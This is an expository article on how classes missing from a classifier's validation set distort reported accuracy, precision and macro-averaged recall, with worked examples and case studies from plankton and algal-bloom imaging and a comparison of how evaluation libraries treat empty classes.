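# Classes missing from a classifier's validation set: what the reported accuracy leaves out

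## How a class missing from the validation set escapes the score

If the labelled sample used to test a plankton camera's software contains no images of a certain alga, the test score does not measure how the software will label that alga when it appears in the lake. Readers cannot tell from the score that the alga was missing, because the score is a single percentage computed over only the classes in the sample.

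An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Biologists use classifiers to count plankton in water, pollen grains in air and animals in front of automatic cameras, work that otherwise takes an expert many hours. Before relying on the counts, they compare the program's labels with a person's, and the share that agree becomes the published accuracy. *Integrating Machine Learning with Flow-Imaging Microscopy for Automated Monitoring of Algal Blooms* (Khan, Gincley and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical figure. The researchers built a classifier for ARTiMiS, a low-cost microscope that photographs particles in lake water, using about 4,000 labelled images in 12 classes. It reached 95% accuracy on images from those classes, which they had chosen for their abundance at the sampling sites and their practical importance, such as toxin production. The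 95% does not cover the many other kinds of particle in lake water.

### Terms and measures

The training set is the labelled images used to fit the classifier. The validation set is a separate labelled sample used to measure the finished classifier's performance. Many researchers, including Khan and colleagues, call this sample the test set and use "validation" for the images that guide tuning. Here, "validation set" always means the sample behind the reported score. Deployment is routine use on new, unlabelled images.

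A closed-set classifier has to give every image one of the labels in its training set. It usually does this with a softmax function at the end of a neural network. The network computes one number for each class. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results, which yields positive values that add up to one. The class with the largest value becomes the label, and that value is the confidence score. A classifier with twelve algal classes has no output for anything else, so its twelve values add up to one even for a photograph of a sand grain. An operator can set a rejection threshold, a confidence score below which the program puts an image aside as unknown, but this helps only if unfamiliar images get low scores.

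A confusion matrix is a table showing the number of images for each pair of true class and assigned label. Accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier labels correctly. The recall of a class is the share of its members that the classifier labels correctly, and its precision is the share of images given that label that belong to the class. Macro-averaged recall is the unweighted mean of the class recalls, so a class with ten images counts as much as a class with ten thousand.

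Accuracy, recall and precision respond differently when the mix of classes changes. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) describes accuracy as "strictly tied to the class prevalences" of one data set. The recall of a class depends only on that class's own images. Its precision also depends on how many images of other classes there are to be mislabeled as that class, so it can change even when the class itself has not. Most of the trouble with missing classes comes from their effect on precision.

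### In training or not, in validation or not

A missing class is one that occurs in deployment but has no example in the validation set. The training set may still contain it, and what can go wrong depends on whether it does.

| | In the validation set | Not in the validation set |
|---|---|---|
| In the training set | Validated class: the classifier may confuse it with other classes, and the score counts those errors | Unvalidated class: the classifier may recognise it well or badly, and the score is the same either way |
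| Not in the training set | Unknown class with validation examples: a closed-set classifier mislabels every image, and the score counts every error | Unknown class without validation examples: a closed-set classifier mislabels every image, and the score counts none of the errors |

Evaluation is designed to measure confusions among the validated classes, and it does that well. It can also expose an unknown class if the validation set includes examples of it. Such a class lowers accuracy because the classifier cannot label any of its images correctly, and the confusion matrix shows which labels they receive instead. Most may be assigned to one or two similar-looking known classes, a pattern called absorption below. The evaluation exposes the class only if the evaluator keeps these images. Deleting them because the classifier has no label for them, which can sound reasonable, removes the class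 from the validation set and so moves it from the left column of the table to the right.

A class missing from the validation set can appear in the validation results only when the classifier assigns its label to images of other classes. Every such label is an error, so the measured precision for the class is zero, however high its precision in the field.

*Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan (2026)* contains a small, clear example of a missing class. The researchers trained a classifier on PlantVillage, a public collection, to sort photographs of maize leaves into healthy and diseased. To test it on pictures from elsewhere, they took a second collection of 4,188 images and removed the 3,852 that were copies of PlantVillage pictures. The remaining 336 all showed diseased leaves, because every picture in the second collection's healthy folder came from PlantVillage. The researchers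 therefore reported recall for diseased leaves and stated that they could not measure the rate of false alarms on healthy ones. They were right not to report more, because a program that answered "diseased" to every photograph would have scored 100% on those 336 images in recall, precision and accuracy.

Unvalidated classes are common wherever a few classes are abundant and most are rare, since the scarce examples tend to go into training. In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) report that the median class has three examples outside training in Pl@ntNet-300K and two in iNaturalist-2018, both large collections of species photographs. With medians that low, classes with none are not unusual.

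### Bounds on accuracy in deployment

Accuracy is a weighted average of recalls. Write f(k) for the share of class k among deployment images and R(k) for its recall. Then

deployment accuracy = f(1)R(1) + f(2)R(2) + … + f(n)R(n),

where the sum runs over every class that occurs. Validation accuracy, V, is the same kind of sum with the validation frequencies as weights, and it runs only over the classes in the sample.

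Suppose that missing classes make up a share q of deployment, while the validated classes keep their recalls and their frequencies relative to one another. Each validated class then shrinks by the same factor, 1 − q, and together they contribute (1 − q)V. The missing classes contribute q times their own average recall, r:

deployment accuracy = (1 − q)V + qr.

The validation set measures V, the accuracy on the classes it contains, but doesn't constrain r, the accuracy on the missing classes. If the missing classes are all unvalidated, r can be anything from 0 to 1, so deployment accuracy lies between (1 − q)V and (1 − q)V + q, where q is the share of deployment inputs that belong to missing classes. If they are all unknown and the classifier is closed-set, it can't output the correct label, so r is 0 and deployment accuracy is (1 − q)V. For a closed-set classifier with missing classes of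 both kinds, the upper limit is (1 − q)V plus the share of deployment inputs that belong to unvalidated classes.

Subtracting the deployment accuracy from V gives q(V − r). A missing class therefore does not lower accuracy if the classifier recognises it as well as the rest, and raises it if the classifier recognises it better. The bounds give the range of deployment accuracies that the validation result allows, without predicting a failure. The width of that range equals the missing classes' share of deployment inputs, so collecting more images of the classes already in the sample does not narrow it.

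A finished classifier usually labels each image on its own, so the arrival of a new class does not by itself change the recalls of the old ones. A change in how the old classes look can do so, but that is a different source of error. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift (2022)* defines open set label shift as the wider situation in which known classes keep their appearance, their frequencies change, and a novel class may appear. Under that definition, the first assumption, that the old classes' recalls stay the same, can hold while the second, that their relative frequencies stay the same, fails. Replacing V with the average of the measured recalls, weighted by the new frequencies, corrects for this and gives a value between the lowest and highest of those recalls, but r has no such correction.

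### A worked example

Suppose a classifier is trained on three species, A, B and C, but its validation set has 700 images of A, 300 of B and none of C. The classifier labels 672 images of A correctly, a recall of 0.96, and 270 of B, a recall of 0.90. It mislabels the other 28 images of A as B and the other 30 images of B as A. Its accuracy is 942 out of 1,000, or 94.2%. It labels 298 images as B, 270 of them correctly, so its precision for B is 90.6% and its count of B is off by less than one per cent. From these results, the classifier appears to work well for measuring how much B is in the water.

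In deployment, 56% of the images show A, 24% show B and 20% show C. The ratio of A to B is still seven to three, and the classifier's recall on each is unchanged. It labels 80% of the C images as B and the other 20% correctly. For 10,000 images, the counts are as follows.

| True class | Images | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,600 | 5,376 | 224 | 0 |
| B | 2,400 | 240 | 2,160 | 0 |
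| C | 2,000 | 0 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,616 | 3,984 | 400 |

The correct labels add up to 7,936, so accuracy has fallen from 94.2% to 79.4%. The formula gives the same result: 0.8 × 0.942 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.794. Someone with only the validation results and q could have placed accuracy between 75.4% and 95.4%. The reported 94.2% is near the top of that range. If the classifier had no label for C, accuracy would have been exactly at the lower bound of 75.4%.

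B is affected much more than the drop in accuracy suggests. Its recall is still 0.90, but only 2,160 of the 3,984 images labeled B show B, so precision has fallen from 90.6% to 54.2%. A count of B based on these labels is 66% too high, while the count of A is off by 0.3%. If B is a toxic alga and C a harmless one that resembles it, the monitor reports a bloom two-thirds larger than the real one. If C is toxic and B is harmless, the monitor records C only 400 times, although it occurs 2,000 times.

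A smaller share of C would not remove the problem. If C makes up 5% of deployment images and everything else stays in proportion, accuracy is 90.5%, which many users would attribute to ordinary field conditions, but the count of B is still 13% too high. The error in the count depends on how many C images are labeled B relative to the number of true B images, so in a week when B is scarce, a modest amount of C can account for most of the images counted as B.

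### Whether unlabelled deployment images can fill the gap

A well-developed correction uses the labels a classifier assigns to deployment images to account for changes in the frequency of known classes, but it does not cover a class missing from the labelled data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors (2018)* combines the confusion matrix from labelled data with the mix of labels the classifier assigns to new data, and works back to the class frequencies that would have produced that mix. It then weights each class by its frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the old. The method requires every class in the new data to occur in the old, because the denominator is zero for a class with no old examples.

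Ignoring that condition can cause large errors. Suppose the classifier in the example has no label for C, and labels 80% of C images as B and the rest as A. Its labels are then 60.2% A and 39.8% B. A correction that allows only for A and B would estimate that the lake has 58.3% A, 41.7% B and no C, which implies an accuracy of 93.5%. The true share of B is 24% and the true accuracy is 75.4%, but the calculation gives no sign of the error.

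Adding a novel class to the model does not solve the problem by itself either. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that unlabelled data cannot determine the share of a novel class, or what its members look like, without further assumptions. Given any correct description of the deployment images, one can move half of the A images and half of the B images into the novel class without changing the collection as a whole. A field with 56% A, 24% B and 20% of something new therefore yields the same images as a field with 28% A, 12% B and 60% of a novel class that includes many members indistinguishable from A and B. Choosing between these descriptions requires an assumption, for instance that the novel class does not overlap in appearance with the known ones. That assumption is weakest for organisms that a classifier absorbs into a similar-looking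 class, which is where it would be most useful. Liu and colleagues instead assume a particular mathematical relation between the image distributions of the classes, which permits overlap. So q, which the bounds above treat as given, generally has to come from a person looking at deployment images.

The classifier's own weights can also provide information about an unvalidated class. Octadion and colleagues use them for prediction sets, short lists of labels meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability. Setting a separate cut-off for each class normally takes labelled examples of that class, but their method predicts the cut-off from how closely the class's weights resemble those of its neighbours. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, this raised coverage (the share of a class's images whose list contains the true label) by 0.058 for the worst-served class, about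 42% of the gain available to a procedure that could look up the answers. On iNaturalist-2018 it brought no gain. The weights seem to hold some information about which classes will be difficult, but the researchers needed labelled images of the classes they treated as empty to check whether that information was useful.

### What software reports for an empty class

The recall of a class with no true examples is 0 divided by 0, and software packages differ in what they return for it.

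Yardstick, a package for the statistical programming language R, treats the recall of a class with no true members as undefined. For a two-class problem it returns a missing value. For more than two classes it averages only the defined recalls and issues a warning, which lists each empty class and the number of images predicted to belong to it. A test in the package's code (copy on an R Project server, 2024) shows the effect with three items and four possible classes, *a* to *d*. The true classes are *a*, *d* and *d*, and the predictions are *a*, *d* and *c*. Recall is 1 for *a* and 0.5 for *d*. The other two classes have no true members and are left out, so the expected macro-average is 0.75.

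scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library for Python, gives 0.5 for the same three items. By default, the documentation of scikit-learn's *recall_score* explains, the function considers every class that appears among either the true labels or the predictions. That brings in *c*, which one item wrongly received, and leaves out *b*, which appears nowhere. An empty class gets a recall of 0, with a warning. The user can change this through a setting called zero_division, which accepts 0, 1 or "not a number"; the last of these drops the class from the average. In the documentation's own example all six items belong to one class, the classifier gets three right, and the two empty classes receive a recall of 0, 1 or nothing depending on the setting. The macro-average of that one set of predictions is accordingly 0.17, 0.83 or 0.5.

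Scikit-learn is inconsistent in how it treats empty classes, meaning classes absent from the true labels. Its user guide, *Metrics and scoring*, describes balanced accuracy as the macro-average of the class recalls. In a copy of the source code on GitVerse that includes changes for version 1.9, the recall function sets the recall of an empty class to 0, but the balanced-accuracy function discards the class and warns that the predictions contain classes absent from the true labels. The documentation page for *balanced_accuracy_score* does not mention empty classes. TorchEval, an evaluation library from the PyTorch project, sets the recall of an empty class to 0 and ignores the class in the macro-average if it is also absent from the predictions.

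These rules give the following macro-averaged recalls on the worked example's validation set. The right-hand column shows the result when just one of the 28 misread images of A is classified as "C" instead of "B".

| Function | No image labelled C | One image labelled C |
|---|---|---|
| yardstick, recall | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| scikit-learn, recall_score, default setting | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| scikit-learn, recall_score, empty classes dropped | 0.93 | 0.93 |
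| scikit-learn, balanced_accuracy_score | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| TorchEval, recall | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The macro-average in deployment is 0.69, the mean of 0.96, 0.90 and 0.20. No entry in the table estimates it. The 0.93 is an average over two classes that looks like an average over three, and the 0.62 includes an unmeasured recall of 0 for C. The left-hand column is perhaps more troubling, because in that case scikit-learn cannot detect that C exists and issues no warning. A user can prevent this by passing the full list of classes to the function. The per-class report then has a row for C with a "support", or number of true examples, of 0.

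The warnings are also easy to miss. Training software often computes scores on small batches, in which some class is nearly always absent, so the warnings appear repeatedly for harmless reasons. In a GitHub bug report, a user of the imaging toolkit GaNDLF listed scikit-learn's warning about absent classes as a fault because it appeared at every step. At the final evaluation, where the warning matters, someone used to ignoring it during training may well ignore it again.

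### Why the macro-average does not protect a missing class

People choose macro-averages to keep common classes from dominating the score. scikit-learn's user guide recommends them when infrequent classes are important, and Opitz collects the reasons published papers give for using them, including that "all class labels have equal weight in the final score". This is untrue when class C is missing from the validation set, because A and B then have a weight of one half each and C has none.

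Opitz shows that macro-averaged recall stays the same if one multiplies the number of images in each class by any positive factor and keeps the pattern of errors within the class. This is the exact sense in which it does not depend on class frequencies. A class can therefore shrink from 500 images to 5 and keep its full weight, but the result does not cover a class that shrinks to 0, because no positive factor turns 5 into 0. Opitz also shows that macro-averaged recall equals the accuracy after reweighting all classes to the same frequency, with each class weighted in inverse proportion to its number of images. A class with no images would need an infinite weight, which is the same division by zero that makes the correction for shifted frequencies fail.

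Setting the unmeasured recall first to 0 and then to 1 also gives bounds on the macro-average, which are 0.62 and 0.95 in the example. The width of the interval is the number of missing classes divided by the total number of classes, here one third, regardless of how often C occurs. If C made up only 1% of deployment, the bounds on accuracy would be one percentage point apart, but those on the macro-average would still be 33 points apart. Because the macro-average gives every class equal weight, a missing rare class leaves it more uncertain than accuracy, and rare classes are the most likely to be missing.

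Adding one or two images of C removes the warning but does little to make the score more reliable. Octadion and colleagues found that with fewer than about 35 test examples per class, they could not demonstrate an improvement in worst-class coverage even for a procedure that had access to the correct answers. With two images of C in the validation set, its measured recall can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the macro-average can only be 0.62, 0.79 or 0.95. If the true recall is 0.20, there is a 36% chance that the classifier gets at least one of the two images right, and the reported macro-average then overstates the true 0.69 by ten points or more.

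## A microscope for algal blooms in the Great Lakes

Besides reporting 95% accuracy, Khan and colleagues tested their classifier on particles from outside its twelve classes. When it failed on these particles, they tried several ways to fix it.

The intended users are water utilities, whose treatment plant operators need to know which algae are arriving because some produce toxins and others clog filters. The microscope, ARTiMiS, costs about $700 in parts. It pumps water into a channel 0.2 mm deep, stops the flow and photographs what is in the channel. *Introducing ARTiMiS* (Gincley, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presented it as a cheap monitor for microalgae. It worked in systems built to grow particular algae, where unfamiliar particles are unlikely, but such particles are normal in a lake.

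### How the 95% came about

Between April 2022 and November 2023, the Great Lakes Water Authority sent water from three intakes to the laboratory, weekly in summer and every two weeks in winter. Further samples from the Canadian side of Lake St. Clair brought the total to 154. The software finds each particle in a photograph and cuts it out, then discards particles that are out of focus or stuck in the channel. A neural network labels the rest.

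The 3,927 labelled images are split among twelve classes, which range in size from 58 images of the alga *Staurastrum* to 852 of "unidentified colony". Three of the classes are broad groups: unidentified colonies, diatoms (algae with glassy shells) and filaments. The researchers split each class 70:15:15 into training, tuning and test images. They measured the 95% accuracy on the 583 test images, where nine classes scored above 90%. Only eight test images showed *Staurastrum*, so one mistake lowered that class's score to 87.5%.

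### Adding the missing particles

The researchers also tested the network on two groups of particles that they had labelled but kept out of training. One was 643 images of debris, meaning dead or mineral particles of many shapes. The other, which they called "novel", was 250 images of algae outside the twelve classes, such as *Fragilaria*, *Peridinium* and *Cosmarium*. When they added images from both groups to the test, accuracy fell from 95% to 59%.

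The fall in accuracy depends mostly on how many unfamiliar images the researchers added. By the formula for unknown classes, accuracy is 0.95(1 − q), where q is now those images' share of the test. Setting this equal to 0.59 gives a q of 0.38, or about 356 added images beside the 583 original ones. Khan and colleagues give the sizes of the two pools but not the number they drew from each. By the same formula, the network would have scored 81% with 100 added images and 38% with all 893. The researchers also plot the labels that the network gave the added images. These are more informative, because an operator can see from them which counts the debris will inflate.

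None of these percentages is the accuracy in the lake, but adding unknowns still improves a test set, provided that the mix has some basis in the field. That basis was loose in *High throughput in situ imaging reveals widely occurring diel vertical migration*, a 2026 study of phytoplankton in the Skagerrak, between Denmark and Norway. Taxonomists sorted camera images into 90 classes, but the classifier included only the 42 classes with at least 50 images. The researchers added unclassifiable images to make the test set more like a natural sample, but they took these from a different collection, recorded at Utö in the Baltic. The added images test the classifier on unknowns, but they don't establish how common unknowns are in the Skagerrak.

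### Training on debris

Khan and colleagues first tried to fix the problem by adding a thirteenth class, the "known out-of-distribution class", and training the network on part of the debris under that label. They tested it on the rest of the debris and on the novel algae, which were still absent from the training data. Images of either kind counted as correct if the network assigned them to the new class. Accuracy rose from 59% to 67%. The network put 92% of the debris in the new class but only 30% of the novel algae, and assigned the other 70% of the algae to its twelve original classes.

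The 67% is lower than it should be if nothing else had changed. With 38% added images and 95% accuracy on the others, catching even 30% of the additions would have brought the total to 70%, and the network caught far more than 30% of the debris. A different mix of additions doesn't explain the shortfall either. If each image appears once beside the original 583, the lowest total the two pools allow is 75%, which comes from adding all 250 novel algae and no debris. So either the second test contained fewer images of the twelve classes, or the network had become worse at recognising them, with an accuracy of about 83% at most. The second explanation is plausible, since a network with a class for shapeless particles can assign to it ragged colonies and faint cells that the earlier network would have labelled correctly. The overall figure doesn't show which explanation is right, and an operator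 would want to know because in the second case the repair makes the network miss more algae.

The 92% and the 30% also measure different things. The 92% is the recall for debris, which became a validated class once the network had trained on it. Only the 30% measures how the network handles a kind of object absent from its training data. An average of the two would again depend on the mix. It would be 61% with equal numbers of debris and novel algae, and 86% with nine pieces of debris for every novel alga.

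The 30% may be slightly too harsh, because three of the genera that Khan and colleagues list as novel, *Fragilaria*, *Stephanodiscus* and *Cymatopleura*, are diatoms, and the network has a diatom class. If it labelled a *Fragilaria* "diatom", the test counted an error, although a plant operator worried about clogged filters would have received the right warning. Khan and colleagues do not raise this problem, and its effect depends on how many of the 250 were diatoms.

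Training on debris probably helped so little with the novel algae because the network learned to tell debris from algae, which is a different skill from telling the unfamiliar from the familiar. It learned whatever features separate the debris it has seen from the twelve classes, perhaps an irregular outline or the absence of cells. A novel alga has a regular outline and has cells, so on these features it resembles the known algae more than the debris, and one of the twelve outputs scores highest. Han, He and colleagues (2025) describe the general difficulty in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*. They state that a single background class works only if its training images represent everything that belongs in it, and in the sea there is no limit to what belongs in it.

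Their own experiment makes it less likely that debris is simply easier to recognise as foreign. They divided 92 categories of particles from Daya Bay, in southern China, into 54 known classes, 26 classes of unfamiliar plankton and 12 of bubbles, fragments and similar particles, and trained networks only on the known classes. With a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the known images, the networks accepted 35% of the unfamiliar plankton and 37% of the bubbles and particles, so the two kinds were about equally hard to reject without training on outliers. In the Great Lakes study, the network was trained on debris as an outlier, and it accepted 8% of the debris and 70% of the novel algae. The instruments and settings differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast fits the view that the network had learned about debris in particular.

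Outliers can help more if they are chosen for their difficulty. Walker (2021), in *Improving Rare Class Recognition of Marine Plankton With Hard Negative Mining*, favored background images for training that a classifier tends to confuse with the target classes, and found that this improved the detection of novel particle classes. The equivalent for ARTiMiS would be to train the extra class on unfamiliar algae as well as debris, then test it on still other kinds of algae. Khan and colleagues did not vary the contents of the extra class but name this as future work.

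### Three ways to reject an image

Another fix keeps the same list of classes and sets aside any image on which the network's answer looks doubtful. Khan and colleagues compared three versions of it.

The simplest method is softmax thresholding, which rejects images whose confidence score falls below a cut-off. For the network with the debris class, a cut-off with a recall of 65% had a precision of just over 76%, and one that lowered recall to 60% raised precision above 80%. At the second setting, up to a fifth of the labels are still wrong, and the network misses two fifths of the images it should have labelled. Rejected images also drop out of the count, so a threshold can distort estimates of abundance even as it improves the labels.

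Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, normally only during training, to discourage the network from relying on any few of them. In Monte Carlo dropout, it stays on during use. The researchers ran each image through the network 50 times with different units off and averaged the scores. If the same class scores high on every pass, its average stays high. If an image is unlike anything in training, different classes may score highest on different passes, and then the average falls below the cut-off. The method takes more computation because each image needs 50 passes instead of one.

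Class anchor clustering changes the training itself. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, start from a weakness of softmax: adding the same amount to all of a network's outputs leaves the confidence scores unchanged, so ordinary training rewards the differences between outputs and not their actual values. Images of one class can end up scattered, with room between them for strangers. Miller and colleagues treat the outputs as coordinates of a point, one axis per class, and fix a centre for each class ten units along its own axis. Training then minimises

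log(1 + Σ exp(d(y) − d(j))) + 0.1 d(y),

where d(y) is the distance from the image's point to the centre of its true class, d(j) is the distance to another centre, and the sum runs over all the other classes. The first term makes the true centre nearer than the rest, and the second pulls the image towards it. After training, each centre moves to the average position of the training images that the network classified correctly.

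For a new image, the method multiplies the distance to each class centre by one minus that centre's softmin, which is a softmax that favours the smallest distance. The lowest product is the image's rejection score, and the method rejects the image if that score is above a cut-off. With two classes, an image at distances 8 and 9 from the centres has a softmin of 0.73 for the nearer one, so its rejection score is 8 × 0.27, or about 2.2. An image at distances 16 and 17 has a rejection score of 4.3. Its softmin is the same, because the difference between the distances is the same, so a method based only on relative scores could not distinguish the two images.

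This method was a clear advance on collections of everyday photographs, but on the lake particles it had the lowest precision of the three methods at every level of recall. Softmax thresholding did best on the twelve known classes. Monte Carlo dropout rejected the most debris at any given recall, which probably explains why its overall precision was the highest when recall was below 60%, but it did about as well as softmax thresholding on the novel algae. All three methods beat the classifier that could not reject anything.

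The ranking is weak evidence of how the methods compare in general. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues, 2025) applied class anchor clustering to two collections from the Baltic, where it generally came first. The researchers held out some classes as unknowns, trained on the others, and repeated this five times with different classes held out. With one cut-off for all classes, the method rejected between 69% and 76% of the unknown images, depending on the collection and the network. The better result may be due to the amount of training material. Kareinen and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and used 1,000 training images per class, some of them altered copies, while Khan and colleagues had about 2,750 images in all before they made copies. Miller and colleagues had also found their method weaker when it had only four known classes to learn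 from. No one has tested this explanation on the lake images.

The spread in the Baltic results matters more than the ranking. For zooplankton, the best version rejected 76% of unknowns on average, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points over the five runs. The runs used the same camera and method but held out different classes, so much of the variation presumably comes from which organisms were unknown. A rejection rate measured on *Fragilaria* and *Cosmarium* may therefore be a poor guide to how well the classifier would reject a different unknown alga. Accuracy on the known classes did not reveal this variation, as it was 99.4% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

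Precision after rejection still depends on the mix of known and unknown particles. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 380 of them unknown, and a cut-off gives 60% recall and 80% precision. The network labels 372 of the 620 known images correctly and issues 93 wrong labels. If all the wrong labels belong to unknown particles, about a quarter of the unknowns receive a label. In water where 700 of every 1,000 particles are unknown, the same cut-off would give 180 correct labels and 171 wrong ones. Precision would fall to 51%, even though the network would treat each image as before.

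### Filaments from the laboratory

Some of the twelve known classes are better tested than others. The filament class matters most to a utility because it contains *Aphanizomenon*, *Planktothrix* and *Dolichospermum*, three cyanobacteria that the researchers treat as high priorities for the Great Lakes. They grew these in flasks, as single strands, and photographed the cultures with ARTiMiS. Then they pooled the pictures with those of any filaments from the lakes, because the microscope could not reliably distinguish the kinds. Khan and colleagues do not say how many of the class's 385 images came from flasks or discuss the consequences of the pooling, so the rest of this argument is inference.

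Splitting the data by image puts pictures of the same culture in both the training and test sets. Filaments from one flask share a strain, an age, a growth medium and clean surroundings, and a network can score well on the test pictures by recognising these shared features. Lake filaments may be tangled, broken, overgrown or of another species. The test set should contain about 58 filaments. If 48 came from cultures and the network got all of them right, it could miss half of the ten wild ones and still have a recall of 91%. The class was evidently among the nine above 90%, but that result is compatible with either good or poor recognition of wild filaments. Wild filaments would then be almost unvalidated, even though the class that includes them was validated.

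Another part of the same study gives reason to take this seriously. The researchers trained a neural network to detect out-of-focus particles using images from 2022. It scored 92% on held-out images but only 59% on images from the following year, when random guessing would score about 50%. A simpler model, which used twelve measurements of each particle instead of the picture, still scored 89%, so they adopted it. No class was missing here, since both years had sharp and blurred particles. The held-out images were too similar to the training images to reveal the problem. Khan and colleagues report no comparable test on a later year for the network that identifies the algae.

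### Whether a constant error matters

One can object that a monitor does not need exact counts, because if unknown particles inflate every count by the same proportion, a rise in the count still reflects a rise in the number of animals. Capalbo, Letendre and colleagues (2026) rely on this argument in *End-to-End Segmentation and Classification of Zooplankton Using Shadowgraphy and Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their camera records the shadows of zooplankton in the sea. They trained four networks on four classes of animals and two of detritus, with test accuracies between 95.9% and 96.1%. They then ran one network on new video from the Gulf of Mexico, with a confidence threshold of 70%. It made few mistakes on the animals, but it also classified detritus and noise as animals, which inflated the counts by roughly 25%. They concluded that the counts' "statistical relevance still holds", because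 the proportion of such images should stay the same within one body of water.

The argument holds if its premise is true. If c is the number of contaminating images per real animal, the reported count is the true count times 1 + c. Dividing a later count by an earlier one cancels this factor only if c is the same both times. Every series in the table below starts with 800 animals and 200 contaminants, which matches the study's 25%.

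| What happens to the contaminants | Animals | Contaminants | Reported count | True change | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They stay at 25% of the animals | 800 → 400 | 200 → 100 | 1,000 → 500 | −50% | −50% |
| Their number stays the same | 800 → 400 | 200 → 200 | 1,000 → 600 | −50% | −40% |
| They double while the animals stay level | 800 → 800 | 200 → 400 | 1,000 → 1,200 | 0 | +20% |
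| They double while the animals decline | 800 → 600 | 200 → 400 | 1,000 → 1,000 | −25% | 0 |

The second row is awkward for Capalbo and colleagues. They justify a constant proportion by the water's constant properties, but those would more naturally produce a constant number of particles per litre. The proportion would then change whenever the number of animals did, which is when a trend is of interest. For the proportion to stay constant, the detritus has to rise and fall with the animals. That may happen where both gather in the same layer, but one would have to check. Capalbo and colleagues themselves observe that the number of contaminating images varied with water properties and the density of organisms, although they found it consistent within a set of videos.

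An overall error of 25% can also hide large differences between classes. Suppose 900 crustaceans, 100 larvaceans (small, tadpole-shaped animals) and 250 pieces of detritus pass the camera. If the network labels all the detritus as larvaceans, the crustacean count is right, but the larvacean count is 3.5 times the true number. Even if this error were constant, it would invalidate any comparison between the two groups.

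Capalbo and colleagues present a series of 101 videos from about two and a half hours of one morning. They removed points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which left 91. In normally distributed data, only about one point in 370 lies that far out, so something in the water or the processing was producing bursts. The bursts may have been dense patches of animals or clouds of particles, but it is impossible to tell which from the counts.

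The assumption may be good enough over a few hours in one place. Capalbo and colleagues go further and take it to support day-to-day assessments of biodiversity without constant retraining, though their conclusion calls unfamiliar images a major hindrance to automated classification. The Great Lakes samples span 20 months, and in April and May the particles were too sparse for ARTiMiS to detect until the researchers concentrated them with a net. The ratio of debris to algae is unlikely to hold steady from such a sparse spring through the summer bloom.

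A user also could not tell from a high test score that a network handles unfamiliar objects poorly. Among the four shadowgraph networks, the one with the highest test accuracy had difficulty telling unfamiliar objects from valid ones in new video. The network with the lowest test accuracy, 0.15 percentage points behind, handled unfamiliar objects most consistently, and Capalbo and colleagues chose it for use in the field.

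## Confidence thresholds tested on three plankton image collections

If confidence scores reliably identified unfamiliar images, a validation set would not need examples of every class, because the classifier could set aside images of classes it had not trained on. The rejection methods tried on Great Lakes water did this only partly, for one classifier and two kinds of unfamiliar particle. In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on three larger collections and also measured how rejection affected estimated abundances.

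### Classes held out as unknown

The ZooScan collection contains scans of zooplankton from the Baltic in 20 categories. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on ten of them, including copepods, water fleas and gastropods, and treated the other ten (eight kinds of organism, plus bubbles and fibres) as unknown. They count 22,753 images and do not explain why this differs from the 24,123 counted by Kareinen and colleagues, who published the collection.

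The IFCB collection has 63,074 images of Baltic phytoplankton from the Imaging FlowCytobot, an instrument that photographs cells as they flow past a camera. Of its 50 categories, 41 were known, and the unknowns were eight kinds of organism and a class of beads. The third collection, ZooLake, has 17,940 images from an underwater camera in Lake Greifensee, Switzerland. Nineteen of its categories were known, and the unknowns were ten kinds of organism and six other categories, such as shed skins and fish.

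The classifier had two parts. The first was DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained on a large, varied collection of unlabeled images. It turns an image into features, a list of numbers that describe the image's appearance. The researchers froze this part, leaving its weights unchanged, and trained only the second part, a linear layer that converts the features into one output per known class. Because the network was fixed, any differences in the results came from the scores and thresholds applied to its outputs.

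| Collection | Known categories | Accuracy on known classes | Known images with confidence of at least 0.90 | Unknown images with confidence of at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZooScan | 10 of 20 | 96.6% | 89.2% | 28.0% |
| IFCB | 41 of 50 | 96.4% | 91.4% | 50.4% |
| ZooLake | 19 of 35 | 97.6% | 91.6% | 38.5% |

An operator who required a confidence of 0.90 would have discarded roughly one known image in ten and still accepted between 28% and 50% of the unknown ones. Accuracy on the known classes does not measure this error. That accuracy is almost the same for ZooScan and IFCB, but the share of confident mistakes is nearly twice as high for IFCB.

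On ZooScan, the classifier gave a confidence of at least 0.90 to 57% of the bubbles and fibres but only 24% of the unknown organisms, even though bubbles and fibres look less like plankton. On ZooLake, the shares were nearly equal, at 38% for bubbles and fibres and 39% for unknown organisms.

### Bivalves counted as gastropods

The wrong labels were also concentrated in a few classes. On ZooScan, most bivalves were labelled as gastropods, and many fibres as calanoid copepods, a group of small crustaceans. The first confusion may arise because both animals have shells, and the second because the copepods' long antennae look like fibres. In the other two collections, each unknown category also went mainly to one or a few known classes.

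The classifier labels most bivalves as gastropods, so a season with many bivalves looks like a season with many gastropods. If the labels had spread evenly over the ten known classes, 100 bivalves would have added about ten to each count. Averaging over more samples does not remove the error, because it raises the gastropod count each time.

Absorption of this kind can happen even in a well-trained network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network that told airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. The training task did not require the network to learn what separates dogs from cats, so it had not learned it.

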